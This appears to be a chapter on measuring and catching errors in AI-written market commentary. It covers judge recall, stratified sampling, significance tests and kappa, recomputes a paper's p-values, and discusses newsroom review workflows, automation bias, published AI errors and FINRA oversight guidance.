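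If each judge misses 20% of wrong comments, independently of the others, one judge catches 80%, a majority of three catches 90%, and two judges catch 96% if a flag from either is enough. Accepting a flag from either also means collecting both judges' false alarms. A good compromise is to have two judges work separately and a third decide the cases where they differ. If money is short, a second judge can check a random part of the sample, which at least shows how much the first one misses.

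Planted errors keep judges alert and give a rough measure of their recall. A judge who finds 17 of 20 planted errors could have a true recall anywhere from 64% to 95%. The evaluator has to remove the planted comments before calculating a system's error rate.

### Drawing the sample

A random sample of all the comments a system would write gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate, but it may contain few difficult cases. Errors may concentrate at the opening, midday and close, when comments report set figures, and on days when the market reverses direction. Very small moves are risky because a difference of 2 yen can separate a rise from a fall, and extreme moves are risky because they are rare in the training data. An evaluator can add comments from these groups to the sample, defining the groups by time and price before anyone reads the output.

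The extra comments would distort a simple average, so the overall rate has to weight each group by its share of all comments. Here is an invented example:

| Group | Share of all comments | Comments judged | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 150 | 3 | 2% |
| Difficult | 15% | 150 | 18 | 12% |

The weighted rate is 0.85 × 2% + 0.15 × 12% = 3.5%. Without weighting, 21 errors in 300 comments would give 7%. A random sample of 300 would have given about the same precision as the weighted figure, but would have contained only about 45 difficult comments.

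Errors also tend to cluster by day. If a system reads the wrong previous close in the morning, it may repeat the mistake until the market shuts. With $m$ comments per day and a correlation of $\rho$ between errors on the same day, the effective sample size is the number of comments divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. At four comments a day and a correlation of 0.5, 300 comments carry as much information as 120 from separate days. Sampling one comment per day avoids this same-day correlation.

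To compare systems, the evaluator should give them all the same price data. Thomson and Reiter used different games for each of their three basketball systems and warn against ranking the systems on those results.

### What 30 comments can show

When Kawarada and colleagues compared price layouts, their judge found between 7 and 14 of each system's 30 comments consistent with the reference. A 95% confidence interval shows how far such a figure might be from the system's long-run rate. The method that produces it captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. Wilson's formula works well for small samples:

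$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of comments, and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% confidence interval. For 7 of 30 comments, the formula gives 0.264 ± 0.146.

| System | Consistent, of 30 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART | 7 | 12% to 41% |
| Bare list of numbers | 8 | 14% to 44% |
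| Python dictionary | 12 | 25% to 58% |
| English sentences | 12 | 25% to 58% |
| Row | 14 | 30% to 64% |

All five intervals overlap, but two systems can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little. Fisher's exact test compares two systems directly. The fine-tuned model and the Row prompt had 21 consistent comments between them, split 7 and 14. If we dealt those 21 at random between two groups of 30, a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a difference significant when the p-value is below 5%.

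Even the 10% overstates the evidence for a difference, because these are the best and worst of five systems, and some gap between best and worst is bound to appear by chance. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that the fine-tuned model was less accurate than the prompts, but much better evidence that the model was usually inconsistent with the reference, since the top of its interval is only 41%.

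If both systems wrote about the same 30 inputs, a paired test could be more informative. It uses only the inputs on which one system was consistent and the other was not. If Row was consistent on every input where the fine-tuned model was, there are 7 such inputs, all in Row's favor, and the p-value is 0.016. If they were never consistent on the same input, there are 14 in Row's favor and 7 in the fine-tuned model's, and the p-value is 0.19. The published totals fit either case, which is a good reason to publish the verdict on every comment.

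Power is the chance that a study will detect a difference of a given size. For true rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar p$, a common formula for the number of comments per system at 80% power is:

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

| True error rates of the two systems | Comments needed per system |
|---|---|
| 77% and 53% | about 65 |
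| 10% and 5% | about 435 |
| 4% and 2% | about 1,140 |

The top row corresponds to the gap between 7 and 14 of 30. Fisher's test is more conservative than the formula assumes, so it needs about 73 comments to detect this gap. With 30, the chance of detecting it was less than half. The lower rows are closer to what an evaluator of current systems might face, and few human evaluations come close to the sample sizes in those rows.

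Even a sample with no errors only puts an upper limit on a system's error rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 300 accurate comments in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is 0.99%, so after 300 comments without an error we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 comments without an error. These figures assume that the judge misses nothing. If the judge catches only 80% of wrong comments, the limit after 300 comments rises from about 1% to about 1.2%.

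### Recomputing a claim of significance

In their later study on choosing examples for prompts, Kawarada and colleagues report that their best prompt beat a fine-tuned model on correctness by 11 wins to 3, with 16 ties. Their sign test drops the ties and asks how often a fair coin would give at least 11 heads in 14 tosses:

$$\frac{364 + 91 + 14 + 1}{2^{14}} = \frac{470}{16{,}384} \approx 0.029$$

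This matches the published p-value, apart from rounding, and the paper marks the difference as significant. But the calculation is one-sided, because it counts only results that favour the new prompt. A two-sided test also counts an equally large win for the fine-tuned model, which doubles the p-value to 0.057. The other comparisons show the same pattern, including those in which the systems described line graphs:

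| Comparison | Wins and losses | One-sided p | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market comments: best prompt and fine-tuned model | 11–3 | 0.029 | 0.057 |
| Market comments: best prompt and random examples | 13–3 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| Market comments: fine-tuned model and random examples | 11–4 | 0.059 | 0.118 |
| Line graphs: selected examples and fine-tuned model | 12–4 | 0.038 | 0.077 |
| Line graphs: selected examples and random examples | 13–5 | 0.048 | 0.096 |

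The paper marks four of these five differences as significant. Only one, the best prompt's lead over random examples on market comments, still has a p-value below 0.05 in a two-sided test.

A one-sided test is legitimate if the researchers decided beforehand to treat a loss for their system, however large, the same as no difference. That is hard to believe here, since a clear win for the fine-tuned model would have been worth reporting. The paper's table labels the test only as a "sign test", so readers have to recompute the values to find out whether it is one-sided or two-sided.

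Each extra pair tested also adds another chance of a lucky result. A simple correction for the three market comparisons divides the 0.05 threshold by three, to 0.017. The lead over random examples is significant at that threshold in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided one.

None of this shows that the prompts were equally good. The 11 to 3 result is some evidence for the best prompt, and a larger sample might well have confirmed it. But the difference between 0.029 and 0.057 comes entirely from a choice about the test, so a conclusion that depends on that choice is not secure.

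### What agreement between judges means

Suppose that two judges each check the same 100 comments:

| | Judge B: wrong | Judge B: accurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: wrong | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Judge A: accurate | 3 | 88 | 91 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

They agree on 92 comments. That sounds impressive, but two judges who flagged comments at random, at the same rates, would agree on about 85. The expected figure is 0.09 × 0.07 + 0.91 × 0.93 = 0.853. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the judges covered:

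$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.853}{1 - 0.853} \approx 0.46$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The result is close to the 0.472 that Kawarada and colleagues report for correctness.

Kappa also depends on how common errors are. Suppose two judges each catch 80% of wrong comments and flag 1% of accurate ones, independently of each other. If half the comments are wrong, their kappa is about 0.65. If only 2% are wrong, it is about 0.49, although the judges are just as good. Evaluators should therefore publish the full table along with kappa.

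Two judges can have a high kappa and still miss the same errors. If both compare each comment with today's prices but never check the previous day's movement, they will both accept "rebounded" where "extended its gains" is right. The missed errors will count as agreement, so their kappa could be 1. Shared training makes this more likely because it can teach both judges the same oversight.

### Estimating the errors that nobody marked

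The same table lets us roughly estimate how many wrong comments both judges missed, assuming that all 12 flagged comments really are wrong. Judge A found 4 of the 7 comments that judge B found, or 57%. If A found the same share of all the wrong comments, then A's 9 finds are 57% of about 16. The judges found 12 between them, so they missed about 4. We can also get this estimate by multiplying the number of comments that only A found by the number that only B found, then dividing by the number that both found, which gives 5 × 3 / 4 = 3.75.

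Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the judges work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. The second assumption is unlikely to hold for errors in market commentary. Suppose there are 40 easy errors and 20 hard ones. Each judge finds 38 of the easy errors, and both find 36 of the same ones. Each finds 4 of the hard errors, and only 1 is found by both. Each judge has then found 42 errors, 37 of them in common, and together they have found 47. The method estimates that they missed about one error, but they missed 13.

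False alarms push the estimate the other way, because they usually come from one judge alone and so look like errors that the other missed. The estimate becomes very unstable when the judges share only a few finds, and it can't be calculated when they share none.

A version for three judges works on Thomson and Reiter's basketball trial, in which all three judges marked 301 of the listed errors and exactly two marked the other 117. If the judges worked independently and each found the same share $q$ of the errors, then:

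$$\frac{117}{301} = \frac{3(1-q)}{q}, \qquad q \approx 0.89$$

This puts the true total at about 434 errors, 16 more than in the final list. But the same calculation gives about 0.91 for number errors and 0.77 for context errors. Some kinds were therefore harder to find, and the real shortfall is probably larger. Such an estimate is best read as a minimum, if someone has first removed the false alarms.

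### What a report of the evaluation should state

ReproHum's laboratories fill in a standard form, the Human Evaluation Datasheet, before they start an experiment. For a check of market comments, the published report should state at least the following:

- the systems and their versions, the dates covered, and the exact data that each system received
- the standard of truth, the full instructions, and the sources that judges could search
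- who the judges were, what they knew about markets, how the evaluator screened, trained and paid them, and whether any had worked on a system
- what the evaluator hid from them and how the order of comments varied
- how the evaluator drew the sample, how many comments came from each group and each day, and the weights behind any overall rate
- how many judges checked each comment, how long they took, and who settled disagreements by what rule
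- how many errors the evaluator planted, what kind they were, and how many each judge found
- the number of wrong, accurate and uncheckable comments for each system, with confidence intervals
- the name of each test, whether it was one-sided or two-sided, how it treated ties, how many comparisons the researchers made, and which of these choices they made before seeing the results
- the table of agreement behind any kappa, and an estimate of missed errors with its assumptions
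- every comment with each judge's separate verdict, or the reason for withholding them

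## Checking comments before they are published

An evaluation estimates how often a system is wrong, but a news desk that uses the system also has to catch individual errors before they are published. It often has only minutes to do this, because comments on a live market soon go out of date.

### A workflow for one comment

The table follows an invented draft through six steps. The draft describes the midday break when the Nikkei 225 stood at 16,349 yen. Its figures are right but its movement term is wrong, a fault seen earlier.

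| Step | Who does it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compute the facts | code | 16,349 − 15,928 = +421. The index also rose the day before, so the term is "extended its gains". |
| 2. Write the text | language model | "The Nikkei 225 rebounded, up 421 yen at 16,349." |
| 3. Recompute from the text | code | Both figures are right. "Rebounded" needs a fall the day before, so the code flags the comment. |
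| 4. Review flagged comments | person | The reviewer changes "rebounded" to "extended its gains". |
| 5. Sample the others | person | The reviewer reads a random share of the comments that passed. |
| 6. Log the correction | code | The log keeps the prices, the draft, the correction and the model version. |

Steps 1 and 3 usually use the same prices. If the data feed supplies a wrong previous close, step 1 computes a wrong change and step 3 confirms it. Using a previous close from a second supplier for the check would catch this error.

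Claims about causes need a separate policy, because a reviewer who had to look up every outside event in the comments would soon fall behind. The desk could forbid such claims altogether, or allow only causes stated in a news item that it gives the model along with the prices. Quotations are easier to check, since code can search the source for the exact words. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) describes an error that this search would have caught, in which the New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of a Canadian politician's views as a quotation from him.

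During trading hours, a comment can become false while it waits for a reviewer, so the code should run again when the reviewer approves the comment. This second run also catches the reviewer's own mistakes, such as mistyped figures.

When the desk changes its model or prompt, it can use the log to test the change. It generates new comments for every stored set of prices and checks their facts, ignoring differences in wording. False alarms belong in the log too, because they show where the check misreads the text. A new model that passes every stored case may still make many errors, because the log contains only the kinds that somebody noticed.

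### Templates and slots

A desk can also use templates so that the language model never writes a figure. A person writes each sentence in advance with gaps, as in "The Nikkei 225 TERM, DIRECTION CHANGE yen at LEVEL", and code fills them in. A wrong figure can then come only from the data or from a bug, and a bug is easy to reproduce.

Templates make the commentary repetitive. If a desk has three templates for the close for each of the four common movement terms, and the terms are equally common, each sentence appears about 20 times in a year of about 245 trading days. Readers who only want the number may not mind. A more serious problem is that a template covers only what its writer foresaw. If the index gains 500 yen by early afternoon and loses nearly all of it before the close, "up 2 yen" is accurate but leaves out the day's main event.

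Slots, which Murakami and colleagues' system used for figures, are a compromise. The model writes the rest of the sentence, and code fills in the figures and the movement term. The code can also reject any draft with a digit outside a slot. But the model can still put the slot for the level where the slot for the change belongs, which produces "up 16,349 yen", or write "in a gloomy session" next to a slot that the code then fills with a large gain. Step 3 is therefore simpler with slots, but still necessary.

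### What a check leaves behind

Suppose 20 of 1,000 comments are wrong, and the automatic check catches 80% of the wrong ones and flags 5% of the accurate ones.

| | Wrong | Accurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

A reviewer reads 65 comments and finds that 16 of them, about one in four, are wrong. Reading 65 comments at random would have turned up only one or two errors. If the reviewer corrects all 16, the desk publishes 4 errors instead of 20.

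Sampling is a weak way to find those 4. A random sample of 100 of the 935 unflagged comments has a 36% chance of including at least one of them:

$$1 - \frac{835 \cdot 834 \cdot 833 \cdot 832}{935 \cdot 934 \cdot 933 \cdot 932} \approx 0.36$$

For a 95% chance of finding at least one missed error in a month's unflagged comments, the reviewer would have to read 493, more than half of them. The sample is more useful for discovering that the check misses a type of error. If the desk handles 1,000 such comments a month and samples 100 of the unflagged ones each month, it has about a 93% chance of finding at least one missed error within six months. One example may be enough to show that, say, the code doesn't recognise "snapped a losing streak" as a movement term.

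As the generating system improves, the reviewer's work becomes duller because a larger share of the flagged comments are correct. If only 5 of 1,000 comments are wrong, the same check flags about 54, of which 4 are wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people tend to stop using an aid that often gives false alarms. So when errors become rare, reducing false alarms may do more good than catching slightly more of the errors.

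### When reading everything is worth the time

Whether to read the unflagged comments as well depends on what a published error costs. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, adapts a model from search theory to this kind of question. Let $\kappa$ be the average time it takes to find an error that is there, $R$ the time to repair it, and $c$ the cost of an error that gets through, all in minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if the probability of an error, $q$, is above a threshold $q^{\dagger}$, and the best time to spend on each text is $V$:

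$$q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c - R}, \qquad V = \kappa \ln\frac{q}{q^{\dagger}}$$

If finding an error takes one minute, repairing it takes another, and a published error takes up 101 minutes of the desk's time in corrections and calls from clients, the threshold is 1%.

| Comments | Probability of an error | Best time on each | Total time | Errors published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, with no automatic check | 2% | 0.7 min | 693 min | 10 |
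| The 65 flagged | 25% | 3.2 min | 208 min | 0.7 |
| The 935 not flagged | 0.4% | none | 0 | 4 |

The automatic check cuts the reviewer's time by more than two thirds and the number of published errors by more than half. Reading the 935 unflagged comments as well is worthwhile only if preventing one published error is worth more than about 235 minutes of the reviewer's time. It could easily be worth that much to a desk whose clients trade on the comments.

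The model assumes that the chance of still missing an error shrinks steadily with time, as in a search of a large area. This assumption fits a long report better than a one-sentence comment, where a reader can check every claim in about a minute. The comparison between the rows of the table therefore matters more than the exact times.

Lijo also derives that a reviewer who thinks the drafts are better than they are will check less and finish sooner, so measuring only time will show an improvement. In a small experiment, an AI reviewer checked briefs of nine figures each, which another model had drafted from US company filings. When the prompt gave the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When it gave a rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. The experiment used a single model and doesn't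 directly show how people would behave, but it is a good reason not to tell a model judge that the drafts are nearly always right.

### How well people catch errors in fluent drafts

In the studies below, someone who knows the subject has to approve a plausible draft or suggestion, a task similar to checking market comments. None of the studies used market comments, and several come from medicine, where researchers have studied the problem more closely.

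Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary-care doctors to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Between 13 and 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. All but one sent at least one faulty reply, as Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports. The doctors were working in their own field, so knowing the subject is not enough to catch errors reliably.

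Seeing a machine's verdict can make people worse at a task they can otherwise do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed were suggestions from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
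|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were staged, so the figures may not apply to a real product. On a news desk, a green tick beside a comment that has passed the automatic check could mislead reviewers in the same way. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes between the error of following wrong advice and that of overlooking problems the aid did not flag. For example, a reviewer who sees "421" highlighted may correct it and never check "rebounded".

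Human checks can also work well. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human checks cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This may be partly because faulty speech recognition often produces obvious nonsense. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot.

### What helps reviewers

The best-supported method is to show the evidence next to the claim. *Traceable Text* (2024) tested summaries of medical notes in which each phrase linked to the passage it came from. When a summary contained a hallucination, people answered questions about it correctly 70% of the time with the links and 12.5% without. They were also faster with the links, taking 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. Their confidence was about the same either way, so people without the links apparently didn't notice how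 badly they were doing, and a desk can't rely on reviewers to report that they are struggling.

Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues (2024), in *GenAudit*, gave reviewers three minutes to find planted errors in the summary of a news article. The reviewers found 62.2% of the wrong words unaided, and 79.4% when a tool highlighted the evidence and suggested corrections. There were only four reviewers, and they were the best of 23 candidates, so ordinary staff would probably find fewer. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the evidence from that of the suggestions.

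The worked example assumed that the reviewer corrects all 16 wrong comments in the queue. At the 62% rate, the reviewer would miss about 6 of them, and the desk would publish about 10 errors instead of 4. At 79%, it would publish about 7. The comparison is rough because a market comment is shorter than a news summary, so its errors should be easier to find.

Linking each claim to its source seems to help more than listing sources at the end of a text. In a user study in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026), a tool that split a summary into claims and showed the evidence for each worked better than a display with ordinary citations. Wrong links could do harm, since a reader may take the link itself as proof. *HoT* (2025), which tested highlighted facts with 63 students, cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

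Market comments have an advantage here, because code can produce the links from the prices. The screen can show "16,349 − 15,928" next to "421 yen" and "previous day: up" next to "rebounded", so a reviewer can check both at a glance. A model judge's explanation of why the comment is correct would be a poor substitute. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase overreliance, though they reduce it when they make the answer easy to verify.

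That research also found that people rely less on a machine's advice when they have to decide before seeing it. Deciding first adds only a few seconds for a one-sentence comment. The reviewer reads the comment beside the source figures, marks it as right or wrong, and only then sees what the automatic check flagged. Flagged and sampled comments can go into the same queue without labels, so that reviewers don't read less carefully when they know a comment has passed the automatic check.

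People are especially likely to skip independent checks under mental strain, according to earlier studies summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). A news desk may therefore need a second reviewer most during the few minutes around the market's opening and close, when many comments arrive together.

### Errors that reached readers

In early 2023, the technology site CNET corrected an explainer on compound interest written with an AI tool. Vice's *CNET defends use of AI blogger after embarrassing 163-word correction* reports that the article claimed $10,000 in a savings account at 3% a year would earn $10,300 in the first year. The account would earn $300, and $10,300 would be its balance at the end of the year. A check that only tests whether a number can be computed from the inputs would therefore have passed the wrong figure.

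In a statement quoted in MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected*, CNET's editor in chief, Connie Guglielmo, wrote that the team audited all 77 stories in the test after someone "rightly" pointed out a factual error. Guglielmo acknowledged that some stories needed correction, a small number of them "substantial correction". Guglielmo also said the tool helped editors create the stories, so having editors in the process did not prevent the errors.

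Bloomberg began adding AI-generated summaries to its articles in January 2025. *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025) quotes a New York Times report that Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of them by the end of March. One article correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but its summary gave the wrong time for a broader tariff action. The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 stories whose summaries Bloomberg had removed after publication. The two counts probably overlap, and neither can be converted to an error rate without the total number of summaries.

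Bloomberg announced that its subject experts evaluated the summaries to "continuously refine the large language model's performance". That describes a way to improve the system over time, but it doesn't mean that a person reads each summary before it is published. A desk that makes a similar statement should say which of the two it means.

These cases became known because the publishers issued corrections. Errors that nobody reports are harder to count, and surveys are a poor way to count them. *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error* (Randall, 2026) covers a survey by Macabacus, which sells productivity software to finance teams. The headline mentions only clients, but 62% of respondents believed that an AI-generated error had reached "a client or internal decision-maker" in the past year. Of these, 46% answered "probably, but no one noticed". The survey therefore measures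 suspicion more than known errors, and it comes from a company whose customers want to avoid such errors.

### What regulators expect

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises brokerage firms. Its rules apply to a broker that sends market comments to its clients, but not to a news service as such. FINRA's *GenAI*, a section of its 2026 oversight report, explains that the existing rules, including those on supervision, communications and record-keeping, apply to generative AI as to any other tool. Firms need a supervisory system that is "reasonably designed" for their business.

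FINRA says only that firms "may want to consider" monitoring a model's outputs, which can include human review and regular checks for errors. It also suggests that firms keep logs of prompts and outputs and record which model version they used and when. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) points out that the report creates no new legal obligations. The section does not require a person to read every AI-written comment before it is published, but a firm that publishes unread comments would still have to show that its supervision was reasonable. The log in step 6 and the monthly sample results would be useful evidence of that.

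FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, a quarter of member firms have now told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. In the new report, FINRA pays particular attention to AI agents that complete tasks with little or no human validation, because they can compound hallucinated errors. It suggests that firms give agents narrow access to their systems, log the agents' actions in detail and make clear who can shut them down. For market comments, narrow access could mean that the program that writes a comment is not allowed to publish it.

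In August, Shaw (2026) reported in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms have clear policies on human oversight of AI. A one-page policy for market comments could specify who reviews flagged comments, how many unflagged comments they sample, and who can stop the system when the sample turns up an error.
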